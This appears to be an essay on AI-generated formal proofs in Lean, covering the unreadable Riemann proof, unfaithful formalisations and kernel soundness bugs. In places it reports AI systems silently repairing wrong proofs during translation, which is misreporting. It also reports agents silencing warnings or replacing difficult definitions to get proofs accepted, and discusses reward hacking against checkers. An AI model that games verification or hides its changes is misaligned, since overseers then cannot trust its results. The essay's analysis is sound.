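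The journal printed replies that November. In *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that a general election can't decide which. W. D. Maurer pointed out that nobody reads a compiler's output either. People had once translated programs into machine code by hand and resisted compilers, but came to trust them. Maurer accepted the point about requirements, writing that a verified program might still send out a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had specified that it shouldn't.

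De Millo and colleagues answered that a short sorting algorithm might interest a mathematician, but the code inside an accounting package would not. They also said there was no objective evidence that proving programs correct worked better than ordinary testing. Lamport later wrote, in a note on his *Letter to the Editor*, that their paper made excellent observations but reached wrong conclusions about verification.

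Lamport and Maurer were right about software. Claude exposed bugs in open-source libraries by writing proofs about them, even though nobody will read all of those proofs. But De Millo and colleagues were right that people come to trust a result by working on it together. The dozens of people who checked the Riemann proof also took part in a social process, which gave others good reason to believe the theorem. That process did not include restating or generalising the argument, the kind of work through which set theorists came to understand forcing.

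### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had already argued about a proof they couldn't read. Under the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but nobody found its fatal flaw for eleven years. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the infinitely many possible maps to a finite set of cases, which a computer took more than 1,000 hours to check. According to Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*, this was the first major theorem whose proof used a computer.

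The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by proof. No person could survey the whole argument, so mathematicians had to accept part of it on the evidence of a computer run, much as a physicist accepts the result of an experiment. He imagined Martian mathematicians who learn to trust a genius called Simon and come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. People have better reasons to trust a computer than the Martians had to trust Simon, but Tymoczko thought those reasons came from engineering and physics, not mathematics.

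Some later philosophers replied that a small program can check a proof even if finding the proof takes a large, specially written program. In a related argument, the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in his *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) that a more convincing and intelligible proof would need more use of the computer. He wanted a program that could output "yes" only if the theorem was true, and he wanted mathematicians to have proved that the program met this condition. Georges Gonthier later used a proof assistant to check the whole argument, as he describes in *Formal Proof*.

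This answers most of Tymoczko's worry, but many mathematicians had a different one. In a passage that jasonhong quotes on a web forum, the mathematician William Thurston wrote that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and that people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. *Proofs Versus Experiments* recounts that critics had complained from the start about the proof's lack of structure and elegance. Robin Thomas helped produce a simpler computer proof in the 1990s, but still wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result was "not yet fully understood".

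### A Riemann proof without a paper

On 20 November 2026 Terence Tao listed three new results, all made with heavy use of AI, in order of how well people had digested them. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), they are:

| Result | What people can read |
|---|---|
| A breakdown in the Euler equations, for fluids without friction | A human-readable proof, also formalised in Lean |
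| A breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations, with no outside force | A paper with a clear strategy that still needs proper writing, and a Lean proof |
| The generalised Riemann hypothesis | Only the Lean proof |

Tao expected Levent Alpöge's proof to take some time to digest, but noted that mathematicians could at least ask its human author for help. Alpöge could give only some help. When he released the proof, he said he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around it. Parts of his outline paraphrased a summary by Claude, which he warned might make no sense. He promised to learn the argument and write it up properly.

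Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, three days after the release, he called his figure of 250,000 pages a joke, and that the true length is about 60,000. At five minutes a page, reading it would take one person two and a half working years. The wrong figure does not affect the theorem, but kernels do not check what an author says about a proof, and Cutts and others had already repeated the number as fact.

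Mathematicians mostly accepted the result but wanted its ideas explained. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand, but thought it would take years to distil its ideas. The Lean and Mathlib communities looked forward to work that would explain them. Landymore, however, describes mathematicians who resent AI companies for publishing rough results and leaving others to verify them.

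That same day the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on the draft, according to Torres. Within about eight hours, several people had told Vakil that their AI models had found problems. Masullo may be able to repair them, but the case shows that a readable argument and an expert reader don't guarantee a correct proof.

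### Can AI explain a proof afterwards?

People began to explain the Riemann proof within days, with help from AI. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and summarises it in three steps. The first step, which contains nearly all the difficulty, shows that certain sums over the prime numbers stay below a limit on ranges arbitrarily far along the number line. Second, a zero with real part greater than 1/2 would eventually push such a sum over the limit, so no such zero exists. Third, the symmetry of the zeta function puts the remaining zeros on the line where the real part is exactly 1/2.

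Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a longer guide, which grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, but its proof of that inequality assumes thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader can therefore follow the end of the argument but still has to rely on Lean for the core. Anthropic's shortened Lean proof also comes in a "readable edition" of about 300,000 lines, four times as long as the compact edition.

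This is quick progress on a proof that mathematicians had expected to study for years, but it isn't evidence that readers learn from the guides. Rubinstein calls his guide a working draft and doesn't report testing it on anyone. A model could also explain a correct proof wrongly, and a kernel can't check the explanation. To find out whether a guide helps, researchers could ask mathematicians to adapt the proof's argument to a related problem, with and without the guide. They could also plant errors in some copies of the guide and see which readers notice.

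### Using a theorem before anyone understands it

Mathematicians can use the Riemann hypothesis without waiting for a good explanation. Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that, if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for the number of primes below *x* is off by less than

√*x* ln *x* / (8π)

for every *x* above 2,657. There are about 1.1 × 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰, far more than anyone has counted, and the formula's error there is now known to be less than 3.7 × 10²⁰. A number theorist can rely on this bound without having read any of Alpöge's proof.

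Researchers have long relied on work they haven't checked. Granville (2023), in *Proof in the Time of Machines*, writes that mathematicians build on a library of papers, books and unwritten knowledge that they assume and hope is correct. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetries, fills more than 10,000 journal pages by about 100 authors. Few people, if any, have read all of it, but mathematicians have used the result for decades. If trusting Lean is an appeal to authority, so is citing a theorem from a journal, and rerunning Lean's kernel is easier than repeating a referee's work.

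In Cutts's analogy, mathematicians used to be both telescope and astronomer, and AI is now taking over as the telescope. Astronomers often see something years before they can explain it, but they keep looking for an explanation. Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, likewise wants to use AI to improve people's understanding of mathematics rather than replace that understanding.

I think these replies show that mathematicians don't need to understand a theorem before believing or using it, but not that understanding is optional in the long run, since a theorem on its own gives people no new methods.

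### Slower releases, readable accounts and named authors

People who want results to be understood ask for different things. One proposal is for AI companies to release results more slowly, which would give experts time to write explanations and other researchers time to finish their own work. Vakil posted Masullo's draft a year earlier than planned because of Anthropic's announcement. But a delay doesn't produce an explanation unless somebody writes one, and meanwhile nobody else can check or use the result.

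Journals or companies could instead make a readable account a condition of publication. Saunders describes a simple model by Tao that suggests how much work this would take. Before AI, a hard problem takes six months to solve and a month to write up, and 90 of 100 solutions get a careful account. If AI cuts solving time to a day but writing time only to three weeks, there are 5,000 solutions and 500 careful accounts. Writing up all 5,000 would take 15,000 weeks, or about 300 working years. A strict rule would therefore hold back most results, including many that a kernel has already accepted. Such a rule makes more sense for the few theorems whose methods other people want to use.

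Requiring a named person to answer for each result would cause much less delay, but it matters what that person must answer for. Under the norm the nine mathematicians restated, Alpöge could not have published in November, because he didn't yet understand the whole argument. A weaker rule would make the author responsible for the formal statement, the checks and an honest description of which parts anyone understands. Alpöge could have met that rule on the day of the release, as long as he gave the correct number of pages.

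## Does the checked statement say what was meant?

It is easy to write a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Kevin Buzzard gives an example on Xena: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, and someone reading quickly would probably accept it too. But it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The correct version must require *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive.

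This mistake does little harm, because a false statement has no proof. A mistake does more harm when it leaves a true statement that is easier to prove than the intended one, since the kernel then accepts the proof and nobody gets a warning.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates both kinds of mistake with the extreme value theorem. Under this theorem, a continuous function on a compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1 including its endpoints, has a maximum.

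| Formal version | What it states about a continuous function *f* on a compact set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | If the set is not empty, some point *x* has *f*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*y*) for every point *y* | The intended theorem |
| "Not empty" is missing | Some point *x* has *f*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*y*) for every point *y* | False, because the empty set has no points |
| "Some" and "every" have changed places | For every point *y*, some point *x* has *f*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*y*) | True but trivial, since *x* can be *y* |

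The paper warns that such errors spread when a library takes in AI-written statements. The second version can spread only if somebody accepts it into the library without a proof. The third has a proof, and a person who sees only its name could cite it as the extreme value theorem. A later Lean proof that needs an actual maximum could not be completed with it.

### A number that doesn't exist

Functions in Lean return a value for every input, even where a mathematician would say there is no answer. For example, Lean gives 0 as the infimum (here the smallest element) of an empty set of natural numbers.

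Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* how this default can hide a mistake. Suppose a textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such number, because *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 is always a solution. It then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and states the identity (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. In Lean, *n* becomes 0 and *r* becomes 1, and the kernel accepts the identity. The formal statement is true, but a reader could take its acceptance as evidence that the textbook's number exists.

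### Why no translator can always be right

The same example leads to their theorem that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation in every case. The textbook can replace *x* + *y* = *n* with any polynomial equation, in any number of unknowns. A faithful translator must then determine whether some *n* leaves the equation without a solution, because if no such *n* exists, the text doesn't define anything.

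To measure how hard such questions are, logicians use the *arithmetical hierarchy*. It sorts yes-or-no questions about natural numbers by how often they switch between "there is" and "for every":

- **Level 0.** A program can always find the answer. Is 1,681 prime?
- **Level 1.** Is there a number with some property that a program can check? A program can try 0, 1, 2 and so on, and will find the number if there is one. If there isn't, the search never ends. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, is at this level.
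- **Level 2.** Is there an *n* such that every *x* has some property that a program can check? Even someone who guesses the right *n* can't confirm it by trying every *x*, because there are infinitely many.
- **Level 3 and above.** Each level adds one more switch.

Every level from level 1 up has questions that no program could settle in general, even if it could look up the answer to any question on the level below. The textbook's definition depends on whether there is an *n* such that every choice of the unknowns fails to solve the equation, which is a level 2 question. With nine or more unknowns, these equations can simulate any computer program, so the questions about them include the hardest at level 2. By adding conditions to the definition of *n*, Bastounis and colleagues construct texts that are just as hard at level 3 and every level above it. Resolving the ambiguity in all mathematical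 texts is therefore beyond every level of the hierarchy.

The theorem is about all possible texts, including ones that nobody would write. An AI system could fail on those and still translate every published paper correctly, so the theorem does not show how often mistakes happen. It also assumes that the translator always either produces a faithful translation or declares that there is none. As the paper acknowledges, a system that sometimes answers "I don't know" can avoid mistakes.

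The theorem also isn't a reason to prefer human translators, who can't answer these questions in general either. A careful person would add the existence of *n* to the formal statement as something to prove. Lean would then accept the passage only with a proof that *n* exists, so the difficulty would move from the translation to the proof, where Lean would catch any mistake.

### A correct theorem with a wrong proof

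Bastounis and colleagues also warn that a model can correct a wrong proof while translating it into Lean. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, and asked for the argument in Lean. The proof factorised the formula as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative at *x* = 0. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), where neither factor is negative for *x* ≥ −1. GPT-6 Astra returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation could conclude that the original proof was right.

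This can happen whenever an AI system revises its code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, but it doesn't check the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different argument.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof contains less obvious mismatches. At one point, the paper solves an equation and bounds the first *m* derivatives of the solution using derivatives of a given function *F*. The paper's bound requires the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, but the closest theorem in the Lean code requires the first *m* + 5.

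The difference comes from how the two arguments add up waves. Both write *F* as a sum of waves in two dimensions, with frequencies *k*. If *F* has *s* bounded derivatives, the wave at frequency *k* has size at most about 1/(1 + |*k*|)*ˢ*. Solving the equation can multiply this by 1 + |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives can multiply it by (1 + |*k*|)*ᵐ*. With the paper's *s* = *m* + 4, the remaining size is 1/(1 + |*k*|)³. With the Lean theorem's *s* = *m* + 5, it is 1/(1 + |*k*|)⁴. In two dimensions the sum over all frequencies is finite for any power above 2, so both arguments work. The paper's estimate is stronger because it requires one fewer derivative of *F*, and the Lean theorem doesn't establish it.

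A second estimate, about pressure, has a different bound and proof in Lean than in the paper. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply the velocity varies, but it holds at every moment, while the paper's holds at almost every moment. When asked about each of the two passages, GPT-6 Astra described the mismatch in just over three minutes. People still had to confirm it by hand, which took much longer.

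Neither mismatch casts doubt on the main theorem. Bastounis and colleagues grant that the Lean code establishes it, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that whether the theorem is true and whether the written argument is right are separate questions. When OpenAI announced the result, Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". That applies to the formal proof, and only indirectly to the paper. The formal proof reaches the same conclusion and has counterparts to the paper's estimates, so it is some evidence that the paper's strategy works. But a researcher who wants to reuse the *m* + 4 estimate for a function with only *m* + 4 derivatives can't rely on Lean for it.

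To check an argument, a translator has to preserve its mistakes. *FaithformBench* (2026) points out that the idea of a faithful translation applies to invalid steps too. A wrong step should become a false formal statement, which Lean will then fail to prove. AI systems find this difficult. *LeanSide* (2026) had experts examine a system that translates the steps of students' proofs:

| Steps in students' proofs | Total | Unfaithful | Share |
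|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 1,038 | 18 | 1.7% |
| Incorrect steps | 117 | 22 | 18.8% |

The system misrepresented only 3.5% of steps overall, but it was about eleven times as likely to misrepresent a wrong step as a correct one. In 12 cases it silently repaired a small error, such as a missing transpose that left two matrices with incompatible sizes. It was instructed to preserve mistakes, but Lean couldn't compile the statements with these errors in them.

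### How common are misstated theorems?

OpenAI's October release is the best-known case. According to Buzzard, around 38 (13%) of the 290 papers with Lean code have code that doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI never said that the code did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalisations were incomplete. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. The mathematician posting as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem.

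The other 252 or so formalisations do state a main theorem, but experts have not necessarily confirmed that they state it correctly. The 13% is therefore the share of formalisations with no main theorem, not a measure of how often theorems are mistranslated.

ATLAS, the library of 26 textbooks that Meta formalised in May, provides more evidence on mistranslation. Language models scored each formal statement out of five on whether it was faithful, whether its proof was genuine and whether the code was well written. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,855 of ATLAS's 4,007 target statements (71.3%) passed, meaning they scored at least three on every criterion.

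Mathematicians with Lean expertise then reviewed one book, on algebraic combinatorics, in which 37 of 39 statements had passed. They found most of it solid, except for the hardest statements. The last two results relied on added axioms instead of proofs. One lemma assumed a formula that should have been proved, and a definition of eigenvectors failed to exclude the zero vector. Under that definition, every number is an eigenvalue of every matrix, because multiplying the zero vector by any matrix or number gives zero.

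Other readers were much harsher. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* quotes a discussion among Lean users in which Jack McCarthy said he had looked at a book with a claimed success rate of 56% (only the book on the geometry of manifolds has that rate) and couldn't find one statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent reported that in algebraic geometry, the system had proved exactly what was already in Mathlib and failed on everything else.

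By contrast, a human expert compared every theorem statement that *M2F* used as a proof target in its textbooks with the original text, and none needed a correction.

These results probably differ so much because the books need different definitions. Mathlib already covers much of basic analysis, which M2F drew on, but has large gaps in differential geometry. Rammal and colleagues describe agents that replaced a difficult object, such as a manifold, with a much simpler one, and this affected every statement that used the object. An average over all 26 books is therefore a poor guide to any one of them. McCarthy's and Nugent's remarks are not a systematic audit, but they show that AI judges can pass a whole book of bad statements.

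Sometimes a formal statement differs from the text because the text is wrong. A theorem in the combinatorics book about numbers of absolute value one fails for (3 + 4*i*)/5, and the Lean version adds the missing condition. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) collected 227 statements from four textbooks and flagged 18 that were false as written or had lost necessary context. A translator that corrects such statements helps a reader who wants true theorems, but it should report the change to anyone checking the book.

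The name of a theorem can be ambiguous too. Connes' rigidity conjecture is, roughly, that certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built from them. In August OpenAI announced a disproof, and *ICC property (T) groups without W∗-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) gives another. Both concern the original conjecture, but mathematicians have also formulated a narrower version for groups called higher rank lattices. Disproving a perfectly faithful Lean version of the original wouldn't settle the narrower one.

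### How much does a person have to read?

Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state formally because Mathlib already defines whole numbers and powers. Mathlib lacks some of the definitions needed to state the Hodge conjecture, a geometry problem that was open when Buzzard discussed it in November. A proposed formal statement of the conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of code in addition to Mathlib.

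The classification of finite simple groups is in between. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it this autumn. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, but only about 5,600 of these contain definitions that affect what the theorem means. They include definitions of all the sporadic groups, which are exceptional cases mostly still missing from Mathlib. At an assumed 100 lines an hour, reading the definitions would take 56 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for the whole import. Somebody still has to read them, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

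He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. Under the classification, every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a wrong definition had replaced one of the sporadic groups with a different group, a real simple group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But if a definition let in too much, the list would only be longer and the theorem would still be true. A successful proof is therefore good evidence that nothing is missing, but weaker evidence that nothing has been added.

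### Which remedies help?

**Trusted libraries** help most when people wrote and checked the definitions before anyone needed them for a particular proof, as with the Riemann hypothesis. Many mathematicians then use the same definitions, so a wrong one is likely to cause trouble in somebody's proof. Bastounis and colleagues warn that one mistranslation in Mathlib could undermine everything built on it. This is a reason to be strict about what enters the library, and AI-generated libraries need the same human checking before people trust them as much.

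**Independent formalisations** can expose a misreading. Two people or systems write the same statement separately, then try to prove the versions equivalent in Lean. Any two true theorems are equivalent, so Lean can prove the real extreme value theorem equivalent to the trivial version. A useful test therefore compares the theorems' conclusions without the assumptions that make them true. On the interval from 0 to 1, excluding the endpoints, the function *f*(*x*) = *x* has no maximum but satisfies the trivial condition, so the conclusions differ. This test still misses a mistake that both writers made.

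**Back-translation** turns the formal statement back into words, so that people who don't know Lean can compare it with the original. Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody must still check that the back-translation is faithful and that it matches the original argument. They are right that this gives no guarantee, but *LeanSide* found errors in the back-translation in only four of its 40 unfaithful cases. In the other 36, the back-translation described the faulty Lean statement correctly, so an attentive reader could have noticed the problem.

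**Proving expected consequences** works well for definitions. Someone who defines *n* as the smallest number for which *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution can try to prove in Lean that the equation has no solution for that *n*. The attempt fails because 0 + 0 = 0, which reveals that Lean has set *n* to 0 by default. A person could catch the bad definition of eigenvectors by trying to prove that 2 is not an eigenvalue of the identity matrix, whose only eigenvalue is 1. The method finds only the mistakes that somebody thinks to test for, but each test takes little effort and stays useful when the definition changes.

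**AI reviewers** can compare every statement with its source. *FaithSieve* (2026) uses a language model to score whether the objects, the direction of the argument and the order of the quantifiers match, and whether the formal statement is empty of content. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project working towards the classification of finite simple groups, uses a separate model to look for changes such as moving part of a theorem's conclusion into its assumptions. ATLAS adds automatic warnings, for example when a proof merely returns one of its own assumptions. These checks help find suspicious statements, but experience with ATLAS suggests that AI reviewers shouldn't make the final decision. *M2F* reaches the same conclusion because the models that review statements may share weaknesses with the models that wrote them. Meta (2026) lists working with Lean experts on faithfulness among its next steps.

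**Disclosing** how a paper's statements differ from their formal versions takes little work. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) has a table that matches its statements with their Lean versions and notes the differences. The paper requires each point of a graph to have at least five connections and the Lean version requires seven, but every random graph in the paper has more than seven, so a reader can see at once that the difference is harmless. Such a table would also have shown that about 38 of OpenAI's formalisations lacked the main theorem, so nobody would have had to discover it.

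### An audit of the statements

People disagree about how far to trust formal statements partly because nobody has measured how often they are wrong across a large body of AI-generated research. Auditing OpenAI's remaining 252 or so formalisations would be a good start. If each took a day on average to check, one expert would need about a year, and a group of 50 about a week. Two experts should judge each statement independently, which would double the work. They would also need a verdict for unclear sources, like the "not decidable" label in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), which applies when reasonable readings of the text lead to different judgments.

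The auditors should report results separately for statements that use only Mathlib's definitions and for those that need new ones. If the first group had almost no errors and the second had many, mathematicians could trust the first after a quick reading and concentrate on the second. Including deliberate mistranslations among the real statements would show how many the experts miss. Projects that already check statements by hand, such as *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), which formalises a probability textbook, could help by publishing how many statements they had to correct.

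Checking whether written arguments are right would require a different test, on papers with known errors. Researchers could ask AI systems to formalise the three papers that OpenAI retracted, step by step, and count how many systems report the sign error and how many correct it without reporting it.

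## Can the checker be fooled?

Even a kernel that works perfectly can accept a proof of the wrong statement, and one with a bug can also accept a proof of a false statement. These failures matter more now that companies train AI systems by rewarding output that passes a check. Such training can encourage *reward hacking*, in which a system passes by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. Xena describes two opposite reactions to Lean. Some people assume that any theorem with Lean code is correct. Others reply that Lean has had a soundness bug and may have more, and that AI systems will exploit them, so we learn little from a Lean check.

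### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The best-known bug involves the Collatz conjecture. Take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. The conjecture is that repeating this always leads to 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI help. It contained no "sorry", and two kernels accepted it: Lean's official one and a week-old version of nanoda, the independent kernel written in Rust. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026), Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file on 28 July to a small proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Anything follows from `False`, so the same trick could also have "proved" the conjecture. Lean's developers posted a fix one hour after Gopinathan's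 report and released a corrected version the same day.

The bug was in the kernel's treatment of *inductive types*, which an author defines by listing the ways to build their members. The natural numbers are a simple case, since each is either 0 or the successor of another. A family tree is more complicated, because each person in it comes with a list of smaller trees. When a type is nested inside a list like this, the kernel rewrites the definition into a simpler form before checking it. If the definition contained an unused piece of information, the rewriting dropped it, so the kernel never checked that piece's type.

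Lean depends on type checks to avoid contradictions. Hales recalls Russell's paradox of 1901, which concerns the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Type theory avoids the paradox by treating any attempt to write down such a set as a syntax error. A kernel that skips a type check loses some of this protection.

Nanoda did make the check that the official kernel missed, but the old version of nanoda had an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had reported the bug, and a fix had come out a week earlier. The false proof used an expression that got past both kernels. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof, so de Moura concludes that independent kernels still work as long as people keep them current.

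Checking a proof with two kernels gives less protection against a deliberate search for a false proof than against accidents. If the kernels contain different mistakes, an honest author is very unlikely to trigger both with one proof, but someone looking for a false proof can try to combine them. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested another explanation for the timing: models able to find such bugs had only just become available.

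### More bugs, and an argument about the kernel

Models helped find other bugs that summer. The Lean (2026) release notes for 22 July credit Patrick Hulin with finding a soundness bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. The Collatz bug was more serious. According to the notes Lean (2026) published with the fix, a false proof could exploit it even when people used `comparator`, the tool they rely on to check untrusted code.

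After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found more programming mistakes, all of which the developers fixed. On 24 August de Moura published a second postmortem, this one on the search for soundness bugs. Breitner writes that people had found very few such bugs in earlier years, and that the short spike in 2026 also affected other proof assistants.

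Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's design makes such bugs more likely. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he objects that Lean's kernel handles inductive types itself. Isabelle builds these types from a few axioms, outside the kernel. The work is tedious, but a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every step.

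Paulson also doubts the value of keeping complete proof terms so that other kernels can check them. He compares this to towing a spare car everywhere, then finding that it doesn't work either when the first car breaks down. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, contains evidence against this second criticism. Nanoda caught all the additional mistakes that Selsam found. This is weaker evidence than catching a false proof that somebody had believed, but it shows that a backup checker often works. In their slides, Lean's developers also value independent kernels because a disagreement between two of them reveals a bug in at least one.

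De Moura also rejects a proposal to restrict *metaprogramming*, the Lean feature that lets authors write programs that build proofs. The Collatz bug could be reached only through such a program, because Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the bad definition. But an attacker can also bypass the front end by writing Lean's compiled files directly or changing the computer's memory. De Moura therefore wants the kernel to reject every bad definition on its own.

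Paulson's first criticism is stronger. Breitner always found the theory behind nested types plausible, but he calls the bookkeeping in that part of the kernel "hairy" and thinks bugs were more likely there. He has since written a tool that builds any inductive type in Lean from five basic ones and proves, as ordinary theorems, that the result follows the expected rules. This is close to what Isabelle does. Lean's developers are also simplifying the kernel's logic, so they have accepted part of the criticism in practice.

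People who care most about soundness could follow Paulson's advice and use HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. But they would have to do without Mathlib, which most AI-generated proofs depend on.

### Kernels with proofs of their own

The developers' main response was to prove that a kernel is sound. Mario Carneiro had been working on this for years with lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean. *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains that Lean is suited to both programming and proving, so people can verify such a kernel in Lean itself. But in July the proof did not yet cover inductive types, and lean4lean had copied the official kernel's method for them, including the Collatz bug. De Moura expects that Carneiro would have found the bug when he reached that part of the proof.

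Breitner tried a quicker way. On 30 July he asked Claude for a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. People could then trust any proof it accepted, even if the program had bugs. After a few weeks the checker handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

His next checker, con-leche, comes with a single proof that covers everything it will ever accept. The proof interprets each type as a set, each term as a member of the set for its type, and `False` as the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, that proof would be a member of the empty set, which is impossible. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes 69%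 as many instructions as the official kernel. A month after de Moura's announcement, mathematicians used it to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked con-leche's proof. If that proof exploited a bug in the official kernel, con-leche could be unsound. But con-leche would accept something false only if it also contained a mistake of its own, and people can check its proof with other kernels.

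A bug in Lean's compiler or *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, could also make con-leche go wrong. To reduce this risk, Breitner had an AI system translate con-leche into Rust. He then used a verification tool called Aeneas to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The Lean and Rust compilers are unlikely to have exactly the same bug.

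Since October, Lean has included four external kernels, con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and one command runs them all after the official kernel. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a site that compares them. The largest projects are harder to check with several kernels. De Moura mentions a project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion lines, and he says the current method for external kernels does not scale that far. People might therefore use fewer kernels on the proofs that are too long for anyone to read.

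### What people still have to trust

The April post *who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) examined a version of zlib that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. The author found no bug in the proved code but did find one in Lean's runtime that could let a program write outside its own memory.

Ilunga (2026), in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, reports another trick. One of Lean's text functions gave different answers in its logical definition and its compiled code, and Ilunga used that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault. The trick works only if a proof relies on the result of compiled code, and Lean then adds an extra axiom to the list of axioms the theorem depends on. The Riemann proof uses only the three standard axioms, so it could not have used a trick of this kind.

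A checker can't protect itself from the operating system and hardware it runs on. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run in which AI found 948 ways for an ordinary user's program to gain greater privileges on Linux. Coopersmith (2026) wrote on a security mailing list that formal proofs gave no protection against Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processors whose behavior differed from people's models of them. Those flaws leaked secret data but did not change the results of calculations, so they are limited evidence of a danger to proof checking. To fool the checker, a hardware fault would have to turn a rejection into an acceptance, and people can repeat the check on different machines.

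**Set theory.** Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency, so con-leche's proof has to assume that a version of set theory is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) explains that Lean's type theory is consistent exactly when ordinary set theory remains consistent after adding infinitely many "inaccessible" sets, which are too large to construct from smaller ones. The paper also proves that any statement about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers is provable in both systems or in neither. If the consistency assumption were false, the problem would be as serious for set theorists as for Lean's users.

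Faults in compilers and operating systems are a bigger worry than a contradiction in set theory. AI systems now find such faults routinely, while a contradiction would be one of the greatest surprises in the history of mathematics. So it makes more sense to run a second checker on a different system than to worry about inaccessible sets.

### Do AI systems exploit these bugs?

The cases above show that AI can help people find flaws in Lean, but not that an AI system asked for a proof will look for a flaw instead. Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. He has seen only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky.

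This is one person's experience, though few people are better placed to notice exploits. A successful exploit would at first look like a proof, so some could have gone unnoticed. But they should not stay hidden for long, because people can rerun old proofs after each bug is fixed, and any proof that relied on the bug will then fail.

Agents take shortcuts outside the kernel, such as silencing Lean's warnings or replacing difficult definitions with easy ones, and neither requires a kernel bug.

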